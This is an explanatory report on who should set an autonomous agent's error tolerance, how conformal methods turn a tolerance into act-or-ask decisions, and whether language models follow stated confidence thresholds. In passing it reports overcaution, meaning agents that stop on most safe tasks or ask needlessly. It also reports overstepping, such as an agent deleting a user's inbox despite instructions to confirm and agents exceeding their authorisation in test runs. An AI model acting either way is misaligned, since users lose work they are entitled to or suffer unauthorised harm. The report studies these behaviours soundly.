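# Who should set the error tolerance of an autonomous agent, and can ordinary users do it well?

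## What is an error tolerance, and who could set it?

An AI agent is software that contains one or more AI models and takes actions, such as clicking buttons, sending messages or running code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without the user's involvement. By this definition, autonomy is separate from ability, so a simple agent that runs unattended in the background has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before each step.

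Companies now sell such agents to ordinary people. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, from October 2026, mentions Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, and quotes a security expert who would love help with email, orders and bills but does not yet trust these products with them. In December 2026 OpenAI extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an assistant notices a $300 price cut on a television the user has just bought, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Someone decided that the assistant needs approval to request the refund but not to notice the price cut or read the policy.

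Suppose a user tells an assistant that handles their email, purchases and files to "send Anna the signed contract", and the address book has two Annas. If a chatbot picked the wrong Anna, the user could correct its reply, but this assistant would already have sent the contract to the wrong person. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives three reasons why such mistakes are hard to manage: many actions are difficult to undo, later steps build on earlier wrong assumptions, and an agent that goes ahead usually does so silently, without recording its guess or giving a person a chance to step in. The assistant therefore needs a way to decide when to go ahead and when to ask which Anna the user means.

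### The terms

An error tolerance is the highest rate or chance of wrong actions that whoever sets it will accept from the agent. A reliability target is the same limit expressed as a success rate, so a 1% error tolerance is a 99% reliability target. Deferral means handing a decision back to a person, by asking, waiting or declining to act. A question-answering system defers by abstaining, which means replying "I don't know". Much of the research is on question answering because answers are easy to mark.

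The confidence threshold is the lowest probability of being right at which the agent acts without asking, and coverage is the share of cases it then handles by itself. How well a threshold works depends on how well calibrated the agent is. For example, a well-calibrated agent succeeds in 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). An agent that states 95% confidence but succeeds 80% of the time will act without asking under a 90% threshold, and will make four times as many mistakes as its stated confidence implies.

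The threshold applies to each decision separately, while the tolerance applies to the whole run of decisions. Suppose the assistant faces 1,000 decisions in a month and is perfectly calibrated. It is 99.5% sure in 600 of them, 96% sure in 250, and 70% sure in 150 (the two Annas). These invented figures give the following results.

| Confidence threshold | Decisions it handles alone | Wrong actions | Error rate among its actions | Questions to the user | Questions it would have got right anyway |
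|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 58 | 5.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 850 | 13 | 1.5% | 150 | 105 |
| 99% | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 400 | 345 |

Here, a 90% threshold produces a 1.5% error rate, not 10%, because most decisions that meet the threshold exceed it by a wide margin. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, instead starts with a stated error limit and derives a threshold from it.

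### Wrongly acting and needlessly asking

The table also shows the two errors an agent can make. It can act wrongly, by going ahead when it should have deferred, or it can ask needlessly, by interrupting the user about something it would have got right and was allowed to do. Moving the threshold from 90% to 99% prevents ten wrong actions but adds 250 questions, 240 of them needless. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong action is than an interruption.

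In a well-known case of an agent wrongly acting, in February 2026, OpenClaw rapidly deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a Meta researcher who works on AI safety and alignment, after she had told it to confirm before acting (Fortune, 2026). OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails and adds that Yue had to intervene physically after failing to stop the agent remotely. Needless asking, the opposite error, can defeat the purpose of having an agent. One participant in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) would rather do a task alone than check every step of an agent's work.

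*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts user complaints into types, including 276 about agents that took consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without permission and 81 about agents that asked when they should have proceeded. The true ratio is probably lower, since people are more likely to complain publicly about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian measured both errors. They wrote 120 hazardous scenarios, in which a necessary detail, check or approval was missing, and 24 safe ones, in which the user had supplied it, and tested seven models on them in a simulated workplace. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, stopped in only 50.8% of the hazardous scenarios but completed 91.7% of the safe ones. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped in 61.7% of the hazardous scenarios but completed only 29.2% of the safe ones. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a written policy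 on when to pause, it stopped in 83.3% of the hazardous scenarios, up from 53.3%, but completed only 4.2% of the safe ones, down from 79.2%. That is a clear drop, from 19 safe scenarios to one, but the exact percentages are not very reliable because there were only 24 safe scenarios.

Reducing one error usually increases the other if the agent's ability to tell its good decisions from its bad ones stays fixed. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes that a more selective system can make fewer errors but answers fewer queries. If the agent's ability improves, both errors can fall. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate component to judge whether a language model's answers to trivia questions were correct. With this component, the system answered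 30.9% of the questions, up from 20.2% with a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence, and the error rate among its answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the component still beat the filter, but a system that always said "I don't know" would have done better than either under the researchers' scoring rule.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian saw a similar result in the workplace scenarios when they moved the check out of the model and into the software that carries out its actions. GPT-4o then stopped in 90.0% of the hazardous scenarios and completed 91.7% of the safe ones. A user with a badly built assistant therefore faces a worse trade-off between preventing harm and getting safe work done than a user with a good one, whatever tolerance each picks.

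### 99% of what?

A reliability figure means little unless you know what it counts. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company keeps its online services running, illustrates this with a target of 99.99%. The target allows 52.56 minutes of downtime a year if it is applied to time, or 250 errors a day if it is applied to requests and the service receives 2.5 million of them daily.

The differences are larger for the assistant. Suppose it takes 50 actions a day, in tasks of ten actions each, and gets 99% of actions right. It then makes an average of one error every two days. If errors are independent, about 90% of tasks and 61% of days are error-free. A user who hears "99% reliable" and expects one bad day in a hundred is imagining an agent that errs about once in 5,000 actions. In practice, errors aren't fully independent, because one wrong assumption tends to spoil the steps after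 it. If errors cluster but their average rate stays the same, more days are error-free, and the remaining days have more errors each.

The choice of denominator can also mislead. An agent that faces 1,000 decisions, defers on 990 and gets one of the remaining ten wrong has an error rate of 0.1% per decision and 10% per action. Both figures are correct, but a seller has an incentive to advertise the lower one.

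An error tolerance also has to specify which errors count. A misfiled newsletter and a contract sent to a stranger are each one error, but the second can do much more harm. Google contrasts a contacts application that fails to load profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else, and considers it right to shut down the whole service in the second case. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look respectable on average. The aviation target they cite, one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, specifies both the unit and the kind of failure.

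An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what the user's task authorised, which is wrong even when it isn't a mistake in the usual sense. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment in supervising an agent, scripts a day of 18 actions, seven of which are overreach. In one, the agent phones the airport unasked, and in another it reads the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Either action might turn out to be useful, and a tolerance that counts only bad results would then allow it. Overreach is common. In a test of 24 combinations of model and surrounding software, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when it did not, though this association does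 not establish that consulting the user caused the difference.

### What the setting looks like

The most direct way to express an error tolerance is as a number. The video question-answering system in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) has a single threshold from 0 to 1, and changing it trades coverage, the share of questions the system answers, against errors. A slider sets the same kind of number, and its ends might be labeled "cautious" and "bold".

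Anthropic and OpenAI instead offer named modes. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three for its browser agent. In "Manual" the agent asks for approval before it acts. In "Auto" it reviews each action for safety, blocks what it judges unsafe and asks when needed. In "Skip" it neither asks nor checks. The options in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* run from "Always ask" through "Allow read actions" and "Allow low-risk actions" to "Allow all actions".

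A standing rule sets in advance whether an agent may take a kind of action freely, must ask first, or may never take it. These rules often apply whichever mode the user has chosen. A user of Claude in Chrome can allow all actions on a trusted site, but the agent will still ask before entering sensitive information there and will never make a purchase.

None of these modes or rules specifies an error rate. A user can choose "Allow low-risk actions", but the setting doesn't specify how often an allowed action goes wrong or what counts as low risk, which the company decides. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include sending an email, deleting a file and buying something, which cover most of what the email-and-purchases assistant is for.

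### Who could set it

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, treat an agent's attitude to risk as a matter between the AI, its user, its developer and society. If we split society into parts and add the employer, we get five candidates for setting the tolerance.

- The user knows best what a lost file or an interruption costs, and lives with both.
- The developer can see errors across all its users, but has its own liability and sales to think about.
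- The organisation that deploys the agent, an employer for instance, answers to clients for what the agent does with their records.
- A regulator can protect third parties, such as the people named in a misdirected contract, at the price of one rule for very different uses.
- The public, through a consultation or a citizens' panel, can speak for those who bear the risk without having chosen the product, though slowly.

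Existing products divide the job of setting an error tolerance among several parties. In Claude in Chrome, the user chooses the mode, a company's administrator can block sites regardless of what the user permits, and Anthropic rules out purchases, new accounts and permanent deletions in every mode. At OpenAI, a managed workspace's policy overrides the member's own setting. When employees build agents and share them with colleagues, actions that change something need human approval by default, but OpenAI lets the agent's author alter this, so a colleague may decide how often the agent asks the user for approval.

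Researchers also disagree about who should decide. Feng and colleagues address developers and treat autonomy as a deliberate design choice. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think the deploying team should choose the balance, because it depends on the stakes, how much friction would burden users, and the applicable law.

### Competence and authority

Whether users can set an error tolerance well is a separate question from whether they have the authority to set it. Experiments can largely answer the first question by testing whether people understand what 1% means and whether their choices get them what they want. Authority depends on whose property is at stake, who else could be hurt, and who is responsible for the damage.

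Understanding a risk is different from being entitled to decide how much of it to take. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention drivers who would happily go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. Such drivers may fully understand the danger, but a self-driving car still should not adopt their appetite for risk, because other people use the road. Someone who is baffled by percentages may be fully entitled to decide how much risk to take with a folder of their own holiday photographs.

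It is harder to say whether people who choose badly lose the authority to choose. Retirement savings look like a case where they do, at least in part. Cautious people who chose each investment themselves would probably pick the safe option every time and end up with less, so financial advisers tend to offer packages that experts control. But Clatterbuck and colleagues also imagine an adviser who stakes a cautious client's savings on an extremely risky bet, and wins. If caution matters only as a way to have more money, the client has lost nothing, and evidence that users choose badly is a good reason to let someone else choose. But if people also care, for its own sake, about what risks others take with their affairs, the client has lost something despite being richer, and an expert's better record does not settle who should decide. The answer may differ between tasks, even for one assistant.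 Most people presumably just want their purchases to be the right item at a fair price. But an assistant that sends messages in the user's name acts as a representative, and Clatterbuck and colleagues think the most plausible view is that a representative should defer to the user's own attitude to risk.

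## How does a stated number become a decision to act or ask?

If the user sets the assistant's error tolerance at 5%, something has to turn that number into a decision to act or ask on each request. One option is to write the number into the model's instructions, with no guarantee that the model will follow it. Another is to enforce it with separate software that checks the model's scores for each possible action against the model's record on past requests. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) took the second approach in *Robots That Ask For Help* with KnowNo, a system that later researchers have built on or used as a benchmark.

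### How KnowNo builds a shortlist

KnowNo uses conformal prediction to derive its threshold from the stated tolerance. In one example, a robot in an office kitchen is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" while a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The procedure has five steps.

1. A language model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth: "an option not listed here".
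2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct, and the software reads off the probability it gives to each letter. Here the plastic bowl scores 0.44 and the metal bowl 0.41.
3. Beforehand, the researchers have put the model through the same exercise on N other requests whose right answers they know. This is the calibration set. For each request they record how far the right action's score fell short of 1, which statisticians call the nonconformity score.
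4. They sort these shortfalls from smallest to largest and take the one in place ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the error tolerance and the brackets mean rounding up. If that shortfall is q̂, the cut-off is 1 − q̂.
5. Every action that scores at least the cut-off goes on a shortlist. If the shortlist holds exactly one action, the robot carries it out. If it holds several, the robot shows them to a person, who picks the right one or, if it isn't there, stops the task.

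The cut-off in the kitchen example is 0.21, so both bowls make the shortlist and the robot asks which one the user means.

The N + 1 in step 4 corrects for the limited size of the calibration set. If the new request comes from the same source as the old ones, its shortfall is equally likely to land in any of N + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it lands in place k or lower is then k/(N + 1), so k has to be at least (N + 1)(1 − ε) for the right action to make the shortlist with probability 1 − ε. The correction matters when the tolerance is small. With 99 calibration cases and a 1% tolerance, k is 99, and the cut-off is the lowest score the right action received in those cases. With 98 cases, k is still 99, but there is no 99th case, so the robot has to shortlist everything and ask every time.

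This argument holds even if the model's scores are poor. The right action then often scores low, so the cut-off drops, the shortlists grow and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues replaced their main model, Google's PaLM 2, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E over A and B. The robot's plans were right 87% of the time with either model, but it needed help on 86% of tasks with GPT-3.5 and 67% with PaLM 2.

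### The same robot at 20%, 5% and 1%

This invented example uses a calibration set of 99 cases, ranked from highest to lowest by the score the model gave the right action. The formula picks the 80th case for a 20% tolerance, the 95th for 5% and the 99th for 1%. The right action scored 0.40, 0.15 and 0.02 in those cases, so these scores become the cut-offs. With these cut-offs, ten new requests turn out as follows.

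| New requests | Top two scores | 20% tolerance (cut-off 0.40) | 5% tolerance (cut-off 0.15) | 1% tolerance (cut-off 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three clear ones | 0.99 and under 0.01 | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Three fairly clear ones | 0.89 and 0.10 | Acts | Acts | Asks |
| Three doubtful ones | 0.63 and 0.36 | Acts | Asks | Asks |
| One with two bowls | 0.46 and 0.43 | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Questions in ten requests | | 1 | 4 | 7 |

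If the scores are accurate probabilities, the right action is missing from the shortlist in about 16%, 5% and 1% of such requests.

A stricter tolerance lowers the conformal cut-off, which is the minimum score for a rival action that the agent cannot yet rule out. At a 1% tolerance, this robot acts without asking only if every rival scores below 0.02. A stricter confidence threshold is higher instead, because it sets a minimum score for the action the agent wants to take.

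Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, measured how much more often an agent must ask for help as its error tolerance tightens. They trained a small language model to steer a simulated agent around a grid of keys, balls and boxes, using a method designed to keep the shortlists short. At a 15% tolerance, the agent finished 92% of its missions without asking a question. This fell to 70% at a 10% tolerance, 50% at 5% and 38% at 4%. The stated tolerance was also a poor forecast of the failure rate, since the agent failed only 3% of missions at a 15% tolerance. Before the training, the same model had to ask at every step to satisfy a 5% tolerance. Any model can satisfy any tolerance by asking at every step, so a buyer learns little from a promise of 95% success without knowing how often the agent asks.

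### What KnowNo achieved

Ren and colleagues calibrated KnowNo on 400 cases for each setting. In a simulation with coloured blocks and bowls and a 15% error tolerance, its success rate came closer overall to the 85% target than those of five alternatives, one of which had the model label itself certain or uncertain. The rate of asking depended heavily on how people phrased their requests. The robot asked for help with 18% of requests that used an unusual word for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, 69% of those that were vague about position, and 79% of those that were vague about number, such as "a few blocks".

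In the next tests, which used real robots, an arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to a simulated person's tastes. The model had only partial information about those tastes. At a 25% tolerance, its plan was right in 76% of 50 trials, compared with 41% when it never asked, but it asked at least once in 92% of the trials. In an office kitchen, at a 15% tolerance, a robot's plan was right for 87% of tasks, compared with 62% when it never asked.

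The kitchen robot asked about 67% of its tasks and decided the other 33% alone, and 13% of all its plans were wrong. If every wrong plan came from a task it decided alone, it got 39% of those tasks wrong. That rate is lower if some of the failures were tasks the person stopped because the right action wasn't on the shortlist. The 15% limit applies to failures across all tasks, including those a person sorted out, so the failure rate among tasks the robot decides alone can be much higher.

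The limit also covers only the choice of action. The kitchen robot sometimes chose correctly but failed to carry out the action, so 24% of its tasks failed even though the stated tolerance was 15%.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks, using the lowest score that the right action receives at any step. The tolerance therefore applies to each task as a whole. A 1% tolerance means that all the steps are right in 99% of tasks, which is much stricter than getting 99% of actions right. The agent has to ask the user more questions as a result, because the cut-off must be low enough for the hardest step.

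### A second budget, for questions

KnowNo keeps its shortlists as short as it can but sets no limit on how often it asks for help. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), which lets the user set two limits, one on failures and one on requests for help.

RCIP adjusts both the cut-off and a "temperature" that sharpens or flattens the model's scores. The software tries a grid of 2,000 cut-offs and five temperatures on 400 calibration cases. For each combination, it runs statistical tests of two hypotheses, that the true failure rate is over budget and that the true rate of asking is over budget, and it keeps the combination only if it can reject both. If none survives, the two budgets are incompatible for that robot, and someone has to relax one. When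 Lidard and colleagues tightened both budgets in a simulation of two cars sharing a set of narrow hallways, the number of surviving combinations fell to zero.

They also avoid some pointless questions. RCIP predicts what the person might want, works out the best action for each possibility, and asks only if the actions differ. A robot that can't tell whether a bin is for "vegetables" or "produce" has no reason to ask before putting a carrot away, because the carrot goes into that bin either way.

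In all four tasks, RCIP asked less often than KnowNo at the same tolerance, and both methods met the target for correct plans.

| Task | Tolerance | KnowNo asks | RCIP asks | Correct plans with no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars in narrow hallways (simulated) | 15% | 58% | 27% | 59% |
| Following a person around a house (simulated) | 15% | 58% | 0% | 61% |
| Sorting household objects | 25% | 98% | 87% | 58% |
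| Sorting with two arms | 25% | 93% | 85% | 40% |

The 0% is hard to interpret because RCIP got 86% of plans right in that task, while a robot that never asks would normally do about as well as one that always takes its top-ranked action, which got 61%. The gains on the two physical tasks are smaller and more believable. Improving the predictor helped more than either method could. In the hallways, RCIP's rate of asking fell from 27% to 4% with a better predictor, then to zero with an even better one.

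The guarantee on how often the robot asks questions is weaker when a task takes several steps. One wrong action puts the robot in a situation that the calibration cases never included, and from there it may ask any number of questions. Lidard and colleagues can therefore guarantee only that the share of tasks in which the robot asks is no higher than the sum of the limits on failures and questions. If the user sets those limits at 15% and 30%, the robot may ask in up to 45% of tasks.

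### Questions and interventions

A person who answers "left or right?" spends a few seconds, while one who has to take over the robot's controls spends far longer. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, a paper from the Robotics: Science and Systems conference, separate the two. Their robot generates ten possible movements, predicts what each would lead to, and has a language model describe the outcomes in words. A second language model scores the descriptions against the user's instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction then produces a shortlist, which has three possible consequences:

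- If it holds one movement, the robot carries it out.
- If it holds several options, the robot asks a clarifying question.
- If it holds only "none of the above", the robot calls for a person to steer it, and later learns from the recording.

Yuan and colleagues compared this with two alternatives: one in which a person watches and steps in at will, and one in which the robot calls for help when several copies of its control software disagree. When the robot had to put a cup into one of two bins, people had to steer about 6% of the time, compared with 10% and 16% for the alternatives. Each question counts as a single time step, so these figures barely reflect the burden of being asked.

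The tolerance was 15%, so the target success rate was 85%. After learning from the recordings, the robot met that target on average in the cup trials, succeeding in 90% of those with clear instructions and 80% of those with ambiguous ones. It fell short when fitting a block into a hole (75% and 70%) and in a simulated task (70% and 65%). Yuan and colleagues blame the component that predicts outcomes, which handles precise contact between objects poorly. Each percentage comes from only 20 trials, so a single trial moves it by five points.

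The paper also shows that a tolerance depends on what counts as right. If an instruction allows two acceptable actions, KnowNo needs only one of them on its shortlist, and may then go ahead with it. The appendix to *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* explains that the newer system tries to shortlist every acceptable action, so that it doesn't guess at a preference the user hasn't stated. Two robots could therefore each have an accurately stated tolerance of 15% and still act differently when told to "just put the cup away" with two bins in front of them. The one using KnowNo may pick a bin, while the one using the newer system should ask.

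### An average over similar cases

All these guarantees are averages. In its basic form, conformal prediction guarantees that the shortlist includes the right action with probability 1 − ε, averaged over new requests and over all possible calibration sets. But researchers collect only one set, which may be unrepresentative. Ren and colleagues therefore allow a 1% chance that the guarantee fails because their set is unrepresentative, and calibrate more strictly to stay within that limit. With 400 cases, a stated tolerance of 15% requires calibrating to roughly 11%. A tolerance of 1% is possible with 400 cases only if the robot always asks, because the method needs at least 459 cases at that level of assurance. A user who wants 1% would in effect be choosing two probabilities, and would need a developer willing to label the extra cases.

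An average error rate can also be low when one group of requests has a high error rate. Suppose the assistant from the previous section handles 1,000 requests, of which 40 involve contacts who share a first name. It gets eight of those 40 wrong, an error rate of 20%, and two of the other 960, so its overall error rate is exactly the promised 1%. A user whose contacts all have different first names sees an error rate of about 0.2%, while a user who writes only to the two Annas sees one message in five go to the wrong person.

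In one of KnowNo's kitchen trials, the robot was told to put the soda in the drawer, when there was a top drawer and a middle one. Its shortlist held only the top drawer, so it didn't ask. The simulated person did want the top drawer, and the trial was counted as a success, but Ren and colleagues read it as a sign that the model is biased towards top drawers. Such a robot would regularly choose the wrong drawer for someone who keeps their soda in the middle one, even if its average success rate over all users was good.

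A stronger guarantee would hold the error rate to 1% within each kind of request. Developers can get closer to this by calibrating each kind separately, but someone has to define the kinds in advance, and each needs at least 99 labelled cases for a 1% tolerance. Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 cases in total, so the lowest tolerance the formula can handle is 1 in 81, or about 1.2%, even without splitting the cases by kind.

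The average also holds only while new requests resemble the calibration cases. If the assistant's user moves to a bigger company and 300 of the next 1,000 requests involve namesakes, the same error rates within each group produce about 61 errors. That is an overall rate of about 6%, six times the stated tolerance. The method gives the user no warning, because the cut-off still reflects the old mix of requests.

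Statisticians call the underlying condition exchangeability, which roughly means that the new case could just as well have been one of the old ones. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this condition as less plausible for agents that take a sequence of actions. Calibrating on whole tasks deals with the dependence between steps but doesn't help when the tasks change.

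A calibrated agent can stay within its error tolerance when conditions change. Wang and colleagues calibrated their agent on the grid of keys, balls and boxes and tested it on a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Failures rose from 1.3% to 4.9% of missions with ordinary training, just within the 5% tolerance, and from 1.3% to 1.9% with their own method. However, the new missions were of the same four types as the old ones, and the agent's initial failure rate was well below the tolerance.

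Finally, the guarantee assumes that whoever answers the robot's questions answers them correctly. When the robot asks 92% of the time, the guarantee depends heavily on this assumption, and wrong answers add failures that the tolerance does not cover.

### Who picked the number?

All four teams of roboticists describe the tolerance as something the user specifies, but in their experiments they chose it themselves. Ren and colleagues chose 15% and 25%, and simulated the person whose tastes the robot had to guess. Lidard and colleagues chose the same two figures. They imagine a user setting the robot's level of autonomy after calibration, but leave learning what users prefer to future work. Yuan and colleagues chose 15%, and Wang and colleagues chose 5% and tried three other values. None of these experiments had a user choose the tolerance or deal with the resulting questions and failures.

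Few households would accept a 25% error rate, so the chosen tolerances probably reflect what the robots could do. At a 25% tolerance, the robot using KnowNo already requested help in more than nine out of ten trials of the physical sorting tasks, so a stricter setting would have left it almost nothing to do alone.

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) leave a different kind of number to the "practitioners" who deploy a model. Their system stops a language model partway through a maths problem if its estimated chance of success falls too low. Practitioners set the value of giving up, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. At a value of 0.6, the model stops once its estimated chance drops below 60%. The error rate still depends on the problems. With the same setting, the answers it completes might be 95% correct on easy problems and 65% correct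 on hard ones. To choose the value, a person has to know how much an unanswered question is worth to them compared with a right answer. Here too, the researchers varied the number themselves.

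## Do AI agents follow the tolerance they are told?

KnowNo and its successors use separate software to compare the model's scores with a cut-off. Most people who use an assistant have no such software and can only type an instruction, such as "don't send anything unless you're 99% sure". The model then has to estimate its own chance of being right and, if the estimate is below 99%, ask the user before sending. Most tests of whether models do this have used trivia questions, which the model can answer or decline.

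### A scoring rule that states the threshold

Much of this research uses a rule that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that language models invent facts partly because tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. They propose telling the model, with each question, to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

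If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 95% sure gains half a point on average by answering, and one that is 80% sure loses one point. At 99%, the penalty is 99 points, so one wrong answer cancels the points from 99 right ones.

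The rule's inventors designed it to test models, and they note that users rarely state a threshold in practice. It is still a convenient way to test whether models follow the threshold they are given, because the best policy at every threshold is known.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of the time: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model was asked 4,326 short factual questions at stated thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) reports that, with one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. At the 50% threshold, GPT-5 averaged 0.18 points a question when it was told how it would be scored and 0.05 when it wasn't.

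At the 75% and 90% thresholds, however, all four models scored below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them. Under the scoring rule, a negative score at 90% means that a user who asked any of these models for 90% certainty would have found more than one in ten of its answers wrong.

The models therefore moved in the right direction but not far enough. We can't tell why from these scores. A model might give the number too little weight, or it might apply the number correctly but overestimate its chance of being right. Having each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed reduced the problem. This raised every model's score at every penalty, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30 at the 50% threshold.

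### One line of format against the number itself

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to separate these explanations. To follow a threshold, a model must be able to abstain, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon tested each requirement on the same questions.

The main evidence covers only small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon used four of them (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B) at three stages of training each, for 12 versions in total. The models answered 500 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 500 questions from PopQA, which Moon sampled evenly from popular to obscure subjects. Moon used half of these questions to compare formats. Moon instructed each model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below the threshold, and told it how abstaining would be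 scored.

At a 75% threshold, the 12 versions abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain", average abstention rose to 91%. But the line did not make the models follow the threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

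| Model (final version) | Rule alone: abstains at 50% / 75% / 90% | With the "I abstain" line: 50% / 75% / 90% |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% / 70% / 68% | 97% / 97% / 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% / 4% / 3% | 82% / 76% / 78% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% / 6% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 94% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% / 10% / 8% | 92% / 93% / 94% |
| Mean of all 12 versions | 24% / 20% / 19% | 93% / 91% / 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% / 17% / 19% | 63% / 66% / 66% |
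| OLMo 2 32B | 40% / 36% / 37% | 97% / 98% / 98% |

One objection is that abstention had little room to rise from 93%. A model that rated almost all its answers as less than 50% likely to be right would also abstain at every threshold, and would be obeying the rule. Moon accepts that this could explain much of the flat pattern with the line. It can't explain the pattern without the line, where abstention had plenty of room to rise. It also doesn't fit four other models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters. With the line in place, they abstained on 38% to 66% of questions, and their abstention rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

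The models were also inconsistent across thresholds. When given only the rule, they declined some questions at a loose threshold but answered them at a stricter one. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average and 40.1% for the worst version. It could not happen if a model's estimate of its chance of being right stayed fixed, but the stated threshold might itself have changed that estimate.

Other changes of wording also had large effects. At the same 75% threshold, average abstention was 24% when Moon stated the rule as point penalties, 35% and 10% under two paraphrases, and 9% when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words. Abstention was higher than with any of these prompts, at 55%, when Moon removed the threshold and told the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know.

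Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain the failure. In a separate test, Moon told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be correct, such as 80%, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to decide whether to give their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rate by only about three percentage points.

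### Applying the threshold outside the model

Moon also had software, instead of the models, decide which answers to release. Each model had to answer every question and then, in a fresh chat, judge whether its answer was true. The software used questions with known answers to convert that judgement into a probability that the answer was true, and released the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold.

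The system now answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 46% at a 50% threshold to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The share of those answers that were right rose from 71% to 82% and then 89%. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered 7–9% of questions whatever the threshold. The external threshold scored clearly better at 50%, mainly because it let more answers through. At 75% the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 90% neither method did much better than abstaining on everything.

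These figures come from a favourable case, because the software learned the conversion from other questions in the same mixture. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, it answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than both the "I abstain" line and never answering. Calibrating on PopQA made the software cautious on TriviaQA, which did no harm. The conformal methods that robots use have the same weakness when new cases differ from those used for calibration.

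### Larger models respond, but imperfectly

Moon's small models may not behave like the ones companies sell. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested larger models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen and Google's Gemma 3 27B. They converted 1,000 difficult factual questions to multiple choice with four options, and first recorded each model's confidence when it had to answer. That confidence predicted which questions the model declined when it was later allowed to abstain.

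To test whether confidence caused the abstentions, researchers altered Gemma's internal activity while it read the question. Pushing the activity towards the pattern of high-confidence answers made Gemma abstain less, and pushing it the other way made it abstain more. At least some models, then, have an internal confidence signal that affects whether they answer.

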